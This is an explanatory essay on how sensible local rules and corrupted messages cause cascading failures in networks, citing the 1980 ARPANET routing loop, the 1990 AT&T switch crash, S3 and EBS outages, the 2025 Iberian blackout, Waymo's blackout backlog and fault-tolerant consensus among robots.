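On 27 October, three copies of a single update were circulating with the numbers 8, 40 and 44. Each of them counted as newer than one of the others:

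| Number the IMP holds | Number that arrives | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 40 > 8 and 40 − 8 = 32 | 40 is newer |
| 40 | 44 | 44 > 40 and 44 − 40 = 4 | 44 is newer |
| 44 | 8 | 8 < 44 and 44 − 8 = 36 | 8 is newer |

The steps from 8 to 40, from 40 to 44 and from 44 back to 8 are 32, 4 and 28. They add up to one full turn of the circle, and none is longer than half a turn, so under the rule none of the three numbers was the oldest. An IMP that accepted 40 in place of 8 sent copies to all its neighbours, did the same for 44, and was then ready to accept 8 again. An IMP would normally reject further copies of an update it had accepted, but here it did so only until the next number arrived.

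Rosen worked out where the three numbers came from by writing them in binary:

44 = 101100

40 = 101000

8 = 001000

Each number is the one above it with a single 1 changed to 0, and the updates were otherwise identical. Rosen concluded that only number 44 was a real update and that faulty hardware had twice dropped a bit. Nobody saw this happen, but the update came from IMP 50, which had malfunctioned just before the failure and then gone off the network, and its neighbour IMP 29 was dropping bits. Genuine updates numbered from 8 to 40 would also have taken more than two and a half minutes to send, and there would have been others with the numbers in between, but there were none.

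The healthy IMPs accepted the damaged copies because the network checked updates for bits lost in transmission but not for bits lost in memory. Every update packet carried a checksum, a short code calculated from the contents that reveals most accidental changes. But when an IMP had to resend an update, it rebuilt the packet from tables in its memory, which had no checksum. An update that had lost a bit in memory therefore went out in a packet that passed the check. The hardware's parity check should have detected single dropped bits, but operators had turned it off because most of its alarms were false and each one halted the machine until someone visited the site.

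Routing was a high-priority process, so the endless updates took most of each IMP's processing time and filled its message buffers. The IMPs then had no room for the short messages neighbours use to test the line between them, so they declared working lines dead. It looked to users as if the physical network had broken.

The engineers first restarted several IMPs in their own building. These worked until they rejoined the network, where their neighbours sent them the bad updates again. Copies of the machines' memory then showed queues filled with updates from IMP 50, numbered 8, 40 and 44 in a repeating pattern. The engineers patched the other IMPs to ignore every update from IMP 50, which was down anyway, and the network recovered.

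According to Rosen, the engineers found this remedy within an hour but needed several more to apply it. Most IMPs had no staff on site, and the control centre could reach them only through the network that had failed. A patch that normally took minutes could take three or four hours. SRI's *Systemic Inadequacies and Other Deficiencies*, a later set of course notes, states that people had to shut down every node by hand before the network could return. Rosen's account of a remote patch is more reliable because he took part in the repair, though he adds that restarting all the IMPs at the same time would have cleared the problem immediately.

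To prevent a repeat, the engineers planned to replace "≤ 32" in the first condition with "< 32". Under the new rule, 40 is no longer newer than 8, so an IMP that holds 8 rejects both other numbers, and the copies die out. The change prevents any loop among numbers produced when one original loses bits one after another. It doesn't prevent every loop, since 0, 21 and 42 would still replace one another indefinitely. Rosen was careful not to promise that related problems would never occur.

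### AT&T, 15 January 1990

AT&T's long-distance network had 114 large computerised 4ESS switches, which routed calls between local telephone companies. They set up each call by exchanging messages over a separate signalling network. According to the AT&T report that Kemp passed on to an online telephone digest (*AT&T Crash Statement*, 1990), the failure began at about 2:30 p.m. with a minor hardware problem in a New York switch. The switch stopped accepting new calls for four to six seconds while it ran a standard recovery routine. It also sent the switches connected to it messages requesting no new calls, and those switches marked it as out of service.

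All of this was normal, and callers would not usually have noticed. The trouble began when New York returned to service. *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990) reproduces an explanation that Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, gave to the trade magazine *Telephony*. Under the old software, a recovered switch sent an explicit message that it was working again, and its neighbours double-checked. AT&T had replaced that program in mid-December. Under the new one, a recovered switch began sending call attempts without announcing its recovery, and the first attempt also served as a status message, leading each neighbour to mark the switch as back in service.

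If two call attempts from New York arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other in the several seconds after that first call attempt, the neighbour's program damaged some of its own data. The processor that handled signalling detected the damage and took itself out of service to restart. Each switch had a duplicate processor, which then took over, but it ran the same program, and a second pair of closely spaced messages disabled it in the same way. This cut the switch off from the signalling network.

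Burke (1995) reconstructs the programming mistake in a student paper, *All Circuits are Busy Now*. When a message came from a switch marked as out of service, the program checked whether it had room to record the switch's return. If an earlier message was still waiting there, the program executed a "break", a C command that exits a block of instructions. The program should have exited only the test about the status record and gone on to process the message, but a "break" in that position also exits the larger block around the test. The program therefore skipped the steps that processed the message and set up the pointers to its data, and its next step wrote over other information.

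Burke names a different first fault, a self-test in which the New York switch appeared to be close to its load limit. In AT&T's report and Seese's account, the first fault was a hardware problem, which Seese traces to equipment that connected the switch to its trunk lines. The disagreement hardly affects the explanation of how the failure spread, because anything that made a switch pause and then return to service could have started it. AT&T officials likewise told Sims (1990), in *A.T.&T. Pinpoints Cause of Phone Disruption*, that the malfunction could have begun at any of the switching stations.

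Like the New York switch, each disabled switch then announced that it was out of service, restarted, and began sending call attempts, which disabled the switches connected to it. Seese explained that a switch shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem, but this response spread it. A switch that had recovered could also fail again when a neighbour returned, and switches kept failing and recovering for about nine hours.

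AT&T's engineers first tried their standard procedures, which failed. They then stabilised the network by suspending signalling traffic on the backup links, which reduced the number of messages reaching the affected processors. This worked because the fault occurred only when two messages arrived close together. Suppose a recovering switch sends a neighbour ten call attempts a second at random moments, and the neighbour is vulnerable for three seconds. On average, about three pairs of attempts will arrive within a hundredth of a second of each other. That average falls to about 0.7 at five attempts a second and about 0.1 at two. Halving the traffic removes roughly three-quarters of the dangerous pairs, so a moderate reduction can bring the chain of resets below the threshold at which it spreads.

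AT&T cleared the last link at 11:30 p.m. The next day its engineers returned all the switches to the previous program. They later reproduced the failure in a laboratory, which is strong evidence for their explanation. They had tested the new program thoroughly before installing it, but evidently not with that combination of timing and recovery. The program was meant to let switches reach the backup signalling network more quickly, and engineers had to suspend traffic on those backup links to end the failure.

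The company's public-relations department gave the call figures in a statement included in a collection of messages by Tamkin, Donaldson and colleagues (1990). On a typical business day, the network received 110 million call attempts and completed between 80 and 85 million. On 15 January, a public holiday, it received 148 million and completed 83 million, or 56%. The number completed was about normal for a business day, but 65 million attempts failed, compared with the usual 25 to 30 million, which include busy signals and callers who hang up. Many of the extra attempts were probably people redialling. Later accounts put the number of blocked calls at anywhere from about 5 million, in SRI's course notes, to more than 50 million, in Burke's paper, and neither explains how the calls were counted.

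### Amazon S3, 20 July 2008

S3 stores files for other companies and their websites on many servers. It keeps redundant copies, so it must determine which servers are available before it can choose one for a request, as Amazon explained in a statement quoted in Network Computing's *Amazon S3 Crash Raises Doubts Among Cloud Customers*.

S3 distributed this knowledge with a gossip protocol, in which servers exchange what they know about the state of the system when they make contact, then pass the news to their next contacts. No central server keeps an official list. If every server that has a piece of news passes it to one other server in each round, the number that have it can double each round, growing from one to 1,024 after ten rounds. In practice it takes somewhat longer, because some contacts already have the news. Gossip protocols are popular with engineers because they keep working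 when individual servers fail. They are designed to keep the branching ratio well above the spread threshold of 1 until nearly every server has the news.

Amazon Web Services' *Amazon S3 Availability Event* (2008) reports that error rates began to climb in all S3 data centres at 8:40 a.m. Pacific time, and that ten minutes later very few requests were succeeding. The alarms indicated problems with customer requests in several places at once, so engineers reduced the load in stages, but this had no effect. At 9:41 they found that the servers were having trouble communicating with one another.

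Each time an S3 server contacted another, it first gossiped (exchanged status messages) and only then sent the customer's request. That morning, a disproportionate number of servers had failed while gossiping, and many were spending almost all their time on it, so customers' requests had to wait.

The engineers traced the trouble to a handful of messages in which a single bit had changed. Amazon used checksums throughout S3 to protect customers' files, but not to protect this state information. *Root Cause* (2008), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, gives the same cause.

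The damaged messages were still readable because changing one bit often turns one valid value into another, just as changing a digit in a telephone number produces another telephone number. Suppose a status message uses a single bit to show whether a server is working (1) or has failed (0). If that bit changes, the message still has the right length and format, and every field contains a permitted value. A receiver that checks only whether it can read the message will store the false state and pass it on.

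Amazon did not say which piece of information was wrong, and Finch (2014) notes in *why did CC happen at all?* that it is unclear whether the bit changed in memory or in transmission. Amazon also didn't explain how wrong information led to so much gossip. One of its later repairs reduced gossip about failed servers, which suggests there may have been a loop in which real or false reports of failures produced more gossip, which made more servers fail.

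At 10:32 a.m., the engineers decided to stop all communication between S3 servers, shut down every component that processed requests, and clear the system's state. They had to do this everywhere because deleting the original damaged message would have left copies on other servers. If they had cleared 999 of 1,000 servers, the last one would have started spreading the false state again as soon as it contacted another. With the number of affected servers doubling each round, almost all of them could have had the false state again in about ten rounds.

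By 11:05 a.m., the servers had stopped communicating with each other and their state had been cleared. Restoring communication took until 2:20 p.m. The European location, which had fewer servers, was back to normal at 3:10 p.m., and the American one at 4:58 p.m., more than eight hours after the first errors.

Data Center Knowledge reports that single-bit corruption was also a key issue in an S3 outage a month earlier, on 20 June, when a single load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, corrupted customers' files. That fault damaged data that passed through one machine, whereas the July fault damaged information that every server repeated to others and disabled the service on two continents.

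### How far the three cases match

The three failures differed in ways that affected their repair, though they look similar and writers often present the ARPANET and AT&T failures as examples of the same mechanism.

| | ARPANET | AT&T | Amazon S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the message true? | No, its sequence number was wrong | Yes | No, its state information was wrong |
| Could a further checksum have caught the fault? | Probably, on the tables in memory | No | Probably, on the state messages |
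| What did restarting one machine do? | Its neighbours sent it the bad updates again | It triggered failures in its neighbours | Its neighbours would have sent it the bad state again |
| What ended the failure? | Ignoring updates from one source | Reducing the number of messages | Stopping all messages and clearing the state |

The AT&T failure shows the danger of identical software most clearly. All 114 switches had been running the flawed program for about a month. This shared flaw was a common cause, but by itself it disabled nothing. Without the messages between switches, the New York switch would have paused for a few seconds and the rest would have kept working. The event therefore combined a common cause with a cascade. If half the switches had still been running the old program, each reset could have disabled about half as many neighbours, though in heavy traffic that might still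 have been enough to keep the chain going.

A machine's backup can have the same weakness as the machine. AT&T's duplicate processors failed because they ran the same program and handled the same stream of messages. Microsoft's *Confidence in the Cloud* describes another case, in which a main program regularly copies its data to a backup. If the data are corrupt, the backup receives the corruption and fails soon after taking over.

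The ARPANET's weakness was in the comparison rule itself, not in a programming error like AT&T's. Rosen points out that the routing code worked correctly and produced correct routes. Every IMP followed the rule exactly, but the rule could not put in order three numbers that should never have existed together. More careful programming of the same rule would therefore have made no difference.

Amazon's account does not give enough detail to say how similar the software was from server to server. The servers at least used the same protocol and lacked the same check, which was enough for the false state to spread.

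AT&T had a similar failure in another network eight years later. In April 1998, technicians were upgrading a circuit card in a switch on its frame relay network, which carried data for banks and credit card centres. According to IEEE's *Frame relay outage causes disruption in AT&T network*, no customers used that switch, but it was still connected to the others. The upgrade triggered software flaws and the switch began to loop. A news summary forwarded in Linneweh's *Re: So, Cisco?* (1998) reports that false messages then flooded 145 other switches and shut them down. Customers lost service for 6 to 26 hours. The first switch's workload gave no indication of how much damage it could do.

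Status messages also took precedence over ordinary work in two of the three cases. The ARPANET gave routing high priority, and S3 servers completed their gossip before they handled a request. This is sensible while the messages are few and correct, because a network can't route traffic without information about where it can go, but when the messages multiply, customers lose service first. No such priority appears in the AT&T accounts. Ordinary calls triggered the AT&T failure, so customers' own traffic kept it going. Overload from retries and recovery work can bring down a system even when no program has a flaw of this kind.

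Neumann (1990), in *The computer-related risk of the year*, used the ARPANET and AT&T failures to argue that distributed control is generally no less risky than central control, and in many cases riskier. The two cases partly support this, since both networks could survive the loss of any one machine but failed because of what one machine sent. But two failures are little evidence of how often such events happen. Rosen reports that the ARPANET had run its routing method for a year and a half without a similar problem, and AT&T stated that all its previous outages had been local or regional.

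The AT&T failure differed most from those of the ARPANET and S3 in what happened when a machine restarted. In the ARPANET and S3, false information survived in the memory of the surrounding machines, so operators had to make every machine ignore or erase it. AT&T's switches erased their damaged data each time they reset, and no false record remained elsewhere to return, so they didn't need a coordinated shutdown. But each reset also ended with a burst of call attempts, which put other switches through the same cycle. Once there were too few messages to trigger the flaw, AT&T's engineers could leave the program in place overnight, whereas S3 would still have held the wrong state even with fewer messages.

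## How can true alerts and sensible responses still bring a group down?

Corrupted status messages started the ARPANET and S3 failures, and a programming flaw spread the AT&T failure. A group can also fail when its information is correct and every agent has a good reason for what it does. This happens when agents share a load or a limited resource, such as spare storage or a team of human helpers, and each agent that protects itself leaves the others worse off.

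### How protection moves the load

Suppose ten units, such as pumps, servers or power lines, share a load of 850 equally. Each carries 85 and can safely carry 100. If one develops a fault and disconnects, the other nine carry 94 each. If another disconnects, the remaining eight carry 106 each, which is over the safe limit. Each of the eight now measures a real overload and has good reason to disconnect before it burns out. But when one does, the remaining seven carry 121 each, then six carry 142 each, and soon all of them have disconnected.

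A fixed branching ratio describes this failure poorly, because the first disconnection causes no others and the second causes all the rest. An engineer who tests the group by removing a single unit will therefore see no further disconnections, whichever unit is removed.

In general, if n units each carry a load L and have a capacity C, then after k disconnections each survivor carries nL/(n − k). This exceeds C when:

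k > n(1 − L/C)

With ten units at 85% of capacity, the right-hand side is 1.5, so two disconnections are enough. For the table, we assume that each unit develops a fault on 1% of days, independently of the others.

| Load on each of ten units (capacity 100) | Disconnections that overload the rest | Chance of this on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 85 | 2 | 0.43% |
| 70 | 4 | 0.0002% |

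The units could also respond by reducing the total load. When eight units carry 106 each, cutting the total by 50 would bring them all back to 100, and the group would still deliver about 94% of its service. But a unit that can only stay connected or leave can't reduce the total, because when it leaves, its share passes to the others.

One way to judge a response is by the effect it would have had if only one agent had made it. Disconnecting a single overloaded unit saves that unit and barely affects the others if they have spare capacity. It does harm only when the others are also near their limits. A response can also be poor in itself. If the units disconnect at 90 instead of 100, the first fault, which raises the load to 94, brings down all ten.

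### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal shut down completely. More than 50 million people lost electricity, for up to 16 hours in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and the panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing that day, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), described a cascade in which generators disconnected because the voltage was too high, and called the blackout the first of its kind in Europe.

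Each plant had protective devices that measured the voltage nearby and disconnected equipment if it rose too high. The plants sent one another no messages and affected one another only through the grid they shared, because each disconnection changed the voltage for the rest. Comparing sources or waiting for independent confirmation would not have helped much, since many separate instruments could all correctly measure a high voltage.

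The voltage rose because of reactive power, the power that moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid as electric and magnetic fields build up and collapse. Lightly loaded lines produce more of it than they use, and the surplus raises the voltage. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing the surplus. When a generator that is absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises further and the next generator comes closer to its own limit.

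Sensible actions had already pushed the voltage up. In the half hour before the collapse, power on the grid twice began to oscillate. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which damped the oscillations but left the lines carrying less power. Because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to switch these coils by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of their capacity was connected.

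Large wind and solar plants then cut their output by about 500 MW. Under the Spanish rules of the time, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was. Suppose a plant generates 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If it drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10. The other 10 units stay on a grid that already has too many, so the voltage rises further even though the plant followed its rule.

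The sequence below combines the times in ENTSO-E's briefing with details from Power Magazine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises. Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones reduce output or disconnect, removing another 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
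| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. The link to Morocco has already gone |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three large losses add up to 2,010 MW in about 21 seconds. That is only about 8% of Spain's demand at the time, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 MW. Power Magazine's total of more than 2.5 GW evidently includes the smaller losses. One of these was a rise of about 317 MW in the net demand of local networks, partly because rooftop solar systems switched off. Nineteen seconds passed between the Granada and Badajoz disconnections, but the next losses followed within about a second, far too fast for anyone to switch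 in a reactor by hand.

Both countries had automatic defence plans that disconnect customers in an emergency, the same kind of load reduction that could have saved the eight overloaded units. The plans worked as designed and made no difference. Engineers had built them for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. They do not correct excessive voltage, and disconnecting customers may even raise it further by leaving lines more lightly loaded. Power Magazine reports that, in the panel's simulations, larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating machines to changes in speed, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe.

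Some of the disconnections were wrong in themselves. The panel found generators whose protective devices operated below the voltages the rules required them to withstand, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Like the units that disconnect at 90, these plants made the group more fragile than it needed to be.

The Granada transformer is harder to judge. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the voltage on the 400 kV transmission side was 417.9 kV when the transformer disconnected, below even the 420 kV limit that Portugal and most of Europe use. However, according to Enlit World, the protective device was on the 220 kV side, where conditions could have been different, so this reading does not prove that the device gave a false alarm.

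Correct settings might not have been enough either. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant could therefore follow every rule and still disconnect at or just above a voltage the grid operator was allowed to use. A section of the full report, reposted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), states that voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. On a 400 kV line, that means above 440 kV, where even plants with correct settings could disconnect. It adds that this did not count as a voltage violation under the European incident scale, which requires more than 30 seconds.

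Who was to blame is still disputed. Marina Serrano, head of the association of large Spanish utilities, blamed the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for running the system that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional rotating generators. She also said it had ignored earlier warnings of weak voltage control, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Spain's secretary of state for energy, Joan Groizard, replied in effect that the tools and rules were adequate but companies had to follow them, according to La Nueva España's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026). The Spanish regulator has pursued both sides. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the utility Iberdrola among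 the three companies facing its most serious cases.

ENTSO-E's panel expressly declined to assign liability and found no single root cause. The generators and the operator can each cite its findings against the other, since some generators absorbed less reactive power than required, while the operator relied on reactors that staff switched by hand. The voltage would have stayed under control if enough participants had behaved differently, but quite possibly none of them could have saved the system alone.

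### Failures that outlast their cause

The Iberian cascade ended when there was nothing left to disconnect. In computer systems, sensible responses can keep a group overloaded for hours after the original problem is gone. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this a metastable failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). They drew on a decade of experience with very large systems and found that such failures occur even without broken hardware, wrong settings or software bugs. The root cause is often a feature that engineers added to make the system faster or more reliable.

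Retries are a simple example. Suppose a server can process 100 requests a second and customers' programs make 80 new requests a second. Each program waits one second for an answer and tries at most three times. The server processes requests in the order they arrive, including those whose senders have already stopped waiting.

Now the server pauses for two seconds. In the first second, 80 requests pile up. In the next, 80 new ones arrive along with 80 retries, so 240 are waiting when the server resumes. That is 2.4 seconds of work, and every sender in the queue gives up before its answer is ready. Soon each program uses all three of its attempts, so the server receives 240 requests a second instead of 80, and the queue grows by 140 a second.

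The pause is over and the server is running at full speed, but it spends all its time on answers that nobody is waiting for. A few seconds earlier, it was easily handling 80 requests a second and serving every customer. Demand hasn't changed, but each request is now attempted three times, so the server is stuck receiving 240 a second and serves no one. Because demand is already normal, the queue will shrink only if new requests fall below about 33 a second, so that three attempts for each fit within the server's capacity.

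Retrying is still the right thing for one program to do. If one request in a thousand gets lost at random, retries add about 0.1% to the load and nearly every customer gets an answer. Retries become harmful when a single delay makes thousands of programs retry at the same time.

The earlier examples of metastable failures were simplified versions of failures at Facebook, where the idea originated. For *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports to find out whether such failures also occur elsewhere. They studied 22 cases in detail, from organisations of very different sizes. This establishes that the problem is widespread, but companies choose which incidents to publish, so the reports can't show what share of all outages are metastable.

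The idea is also older than the name. Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought it overstated how new the idea was, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew such problems well. This criticism is about who deserves credit and does not dispute the mechanism.

### Amazon's storage servers, April 2011

One of the best-documented retry storms began with a routine upgrade. Amazon's Elastic Block Store (EBS) provides virtual disks, called volumes, and keeps copies of each on several servers. If a server loses contact with the server that holds the other copy of its data, it treats that server as failed and searches for space to make a new copy. This normally takes milliseconds.

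At 12:47 a.m. on 21 April 2011, Amazon's engineers mistakenly moved traffic from the main network in one data-centre zone onto a backup network that was too small to carry it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011) explains that many servers lost contact with one another. When the engineers reversed the mistake, those servers all began looking for space at once. They quickly filled the free space in the cluster, and those that had found none kept searching. About 13% of the volumes in the zone became stuck, so customers could not read from or write to them.

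The shortage came from the number of servers searching for space at the same time. Suppose a cluster has room for 200 extra copies. If a broken server leaves 20 volumes without a second copy, all 20 can be copied again immediately. If a network fault separates 300 volumes from their copies, only 200 can be copied again, and the servers holding the other 100 keep searching indefinitely. The old copies still take up space because servers keep them until a new copy is confirmed, to avoid losing data.

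Servers did not wait long enough between searches, and a rare bug crashed some of them when they closed many requests at once. The crashes left more volumes without copies, which led to more searching. The failure also reached other zones, because they shared a pool of threads for managing volumes with the damaged zone. Requests to create volumes in the damaged zone waited so long that they filled the pool. At 2:40 a.m. engineers blocked those requests, and the other zones recovered within ten minutes, though they had further trouble later that morning.

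The cluster itself stopped getting worse only after 11:30 a.m., when engineers prevented its servers from contacting others to look for space. Recovery then required more storage. The system would not reuse a failed server until all its data had new copies, so staff had to physically move machines from elsewhere in the region. Of the zone's volumes, all but about 2.2% were back by 12:30 p.m. the next day, and 0.07% could never be fully restored.

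Making a new copy is the right response if the other server is dead, but in this case most of the servers were only out of reach. The loss of contact was real, but the servers responded as if their old copies were lost, and many of those copies still existed after the network came back. Amazon changed the rule so that, after a large interruption, servers would first try to reconnect to their old copies and would wait longer between attempts. The original rule was therefore imperfect even for a single server, but nobody would have noticed if only one server had been searching.

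### Health checks that removed working machines, October 2025

Fourteen years later, another Amazon failure showed how a safety check can remove the capacity it is supposed to protect. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in northern Virginia that began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025. Automation had erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the recovery caused further failures.

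The first was a clear metastable failure. A management system must hold a lease, a temporary record of control, on each physical server before customers can start new virtual machines. Many leases had expired while the database was unreachable. The management system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that renewals timed out before finishing and had to be queued again. It made no progress until engineers limited incoming work and began restarting parts of the system at 4:14 a.m. All the leases had been renewed by 5:28, three hours after the original fault ended.

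New machines could then start, but the system that sends them their network settings had a backlog, so some entered service before their settings arrived. Amazon's Network Load Balancer distributes incoming connections among machines, and a separate health-check system regularly tests each machine and removes any that fails. Healthy machines with incomplete network settings failed these tests, so the system removed them, then returned them to service when they passed the next test.

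This switching added to the load on the health-checking system, which slowed down and delayed its checks. The delays triggered another protective response, which automatically moved traffic away from whole zones. This took working capacity out of service, and if the remaining capacity could not carry the load, customers' connections failed. Other automation responded to the failed checks by shutting down machines used by Lambda, Amazon's service for running small programs, when replacements were still hard to start.

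Amazon's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic transfer. This put all the healthy machines back into service and ended the connection errors. The service worked better without this protection, which stayed off until 2:09 p.m.

Removing one machine that fails a check is a good rule, even if the check is sometimes wrong, because the others can take over its work. If the same rule removes several healthy machines, it can create the overload in the ten-unit example without any machine having failed. Many simultaneous failures are also a reason to doubt the check. If ten machines each fail a check independently 1% of the time, five or more will fail together only about once in 40 million rounds of checks. When half of them fail at once, a shared cause is far more likely, and it may be in the network or the checking system.

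The checks did not account for this, so they treated the fifth failure like the first. Amazon announced that it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove in such a transfer. This limit leaves the rule for a single machine unchanged and applies only when many fail together.

### Robotaxis waiting for people, December 2025

Agents can also overload the people who help them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights at major intersections. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

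The cars belonged to Waymo, which programs them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation from remote staff that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the power cut produced a "concentrated spike" in these requests. A backlog formed, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

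Suppose ten people answer requests from a fleet of cars, and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. On an ordinary day they receive five a minute and answer almost at once. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After 20 minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait ten minutes for a 30-second check. Even if requests then drop back to five a minute, the queue takes about 13 more minutes to clear.

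Waiting cars can also prolong the delay by blocking one another. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first to free the rest. A system that handles each request separately can't easily prioritize those cars. A blocked car may also need help, adding another request to the queue, though Waymo's account does not mention this.

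The backlog also affected people outside the fleet. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo acknowledged at a city hearing that the surge had delayed answers on the hotline that police and firefighters use to get a car moved. During the same period, at least three stopped cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one at the electricity company's site that caused the power cut.

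It is unclear how much of the congestion the requests caused. eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* quotes Waymo's view that the main causes of the gridlock were the scale of the power cut and the number of disabled lights. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since dark traffic lights slow human drivers too. Waymo's admission that its own backlog contributed is stronger evidence, because the company had no reason to make that up.

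For a single car at a dark intersection, asking a person was cautious and reasonable. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The rule had suited a smaller fleet. Waymo said that its confirmation process dated from early deployment and that it was now adapting the process to its current size, according to Reuters's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025). Each car's request relied on few others asking at the same moment, and a citywide power cut is one of the events most likely to make many cars ask at once.

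Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce requests, but cars throughout the fleet will then act on the same information with less human checking. An error in it could make many of them cross too readily at the same time.

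## How can one faulty member mislead a group of vehicles or robots?

Unlike Waymo's stopped cars, which could ask people for help despite a long queue, many groups of robots and vehicles have nobody to ask. They use distributed control, in which each agent adjusts its own speed, position or estimate according to what its neighbours report, and no central computer decides for the group. This avoids a single point of failure, but it also lets a faulty agent influence others it never contacts directly.

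### Agreement by averaging

Suppose a group of robots must agree on a number, such as a common speed. The usual method is for each robot to keep replacing its value with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' values. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, write the rule as:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here xⱼ(t) is agent j's value in round t. The sum covers agent i and its neighbours, and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. When the values converge, the group has reached consensus.

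If three robots start at 100, 0 and 0 and each moves to the average of all three values in every round, they all reach 33 in the first round and stay there. But if the first robot is stuck at 100, the other two move to 33, then 56, then 70, and reach 98 after ten rounds. The two healthy robots agree with each other throughout, so comparing their values would not reveal a problem. LeBlanc and colleagues point out that one agent can bring a whole group to any value by holding its own value constant.

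A larger group only slows this down. If 49 healthy robots start at 0 and all hear one robot stuck at 100, they are past 50 after 35 rounds, or three and a half seconds at ten rounds a second.

### Discarding extreme reports

LeBlanc and colleagues studied a simple defence, in which each agent discards the most extreme reports before averaging. The designer chooses F, the number of faulty agents to tolerate. Each agent then discards the F largest reports above its own value and the F smallest below it. If there are fewer than F reports on one side, it discards all the reports on that side. It averages the remaining reports with its own value.

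Suppose five robots all hear one another, one is stuck at 100, and the others start at 10, 20, 30 and 40. With F = 1, the robot at 20 receives 10, 30, 40 and 100. It discards 10 and 100, then averages 30 and 40 with its own 20 to get 30.

| Round | Healthy robots, plain averaging | Healthy robots, extremes discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| 1 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 25, 30, 30, 30 |
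| 2 | 52, 52, 52, 52 | 28.8, 30, 30, 30 |
| 3 | 61.6, 61.6, 61.6, 61.6 | 29.7, 30, 30, 30 |

With the defence, the healthy robots settle at 30 rather than their true average of 25, because the rule also discards some honest reports. But LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the healthy agents' values stay within their starting range as long as no agent has more than F faulty neighbours. A false value above every healthy one is always among the F largest, so every healthy agent discards it, and the same applies to false values below every healthy one.

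A faulty agent can still influence where in that range the group settles. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents with starting values between 0 and 1 and made the best-connected one faulty. Under plain averaging, the faulty agent moved the others outside their starting range. It could not do this when the others discarded extreme values, but it could potentially still have brought them to any value between 0 and 1 by starting at that value and never changing it. How much this matters depends on how far apart the healthy agents' values start.

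Like waiting for several alerts, discarding extremes can also shut out the one agent that is right.

### How many links the defence needs

An agent that discards reports needs enough reports left to learn from. Suppose F = 1 and six robots form a ring in which each hears only the two beside it. Three adjacent robots start at 0 and the other three at 100. A robot at the boundary holds 0 and hears one 0 and one 100. It discards the 100 and stays at 0, while its neighbour across the boundary discards the 0 and stays at 100. The two halves never agree, although no robot is faulty. Sparse networks fail this way because an agent can't tell a faulty neighbour from one that is its only link to the rest of the group.

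A well-connected network can fail too. LeBlanc and colleagues describe eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent hears the other three in its own group and two in the other group, and splitting the network would require removing five agents. If one group starts at one value, the other group starts at another, and F = 2, every agent discards both reports from the other group and keeps its starting value.

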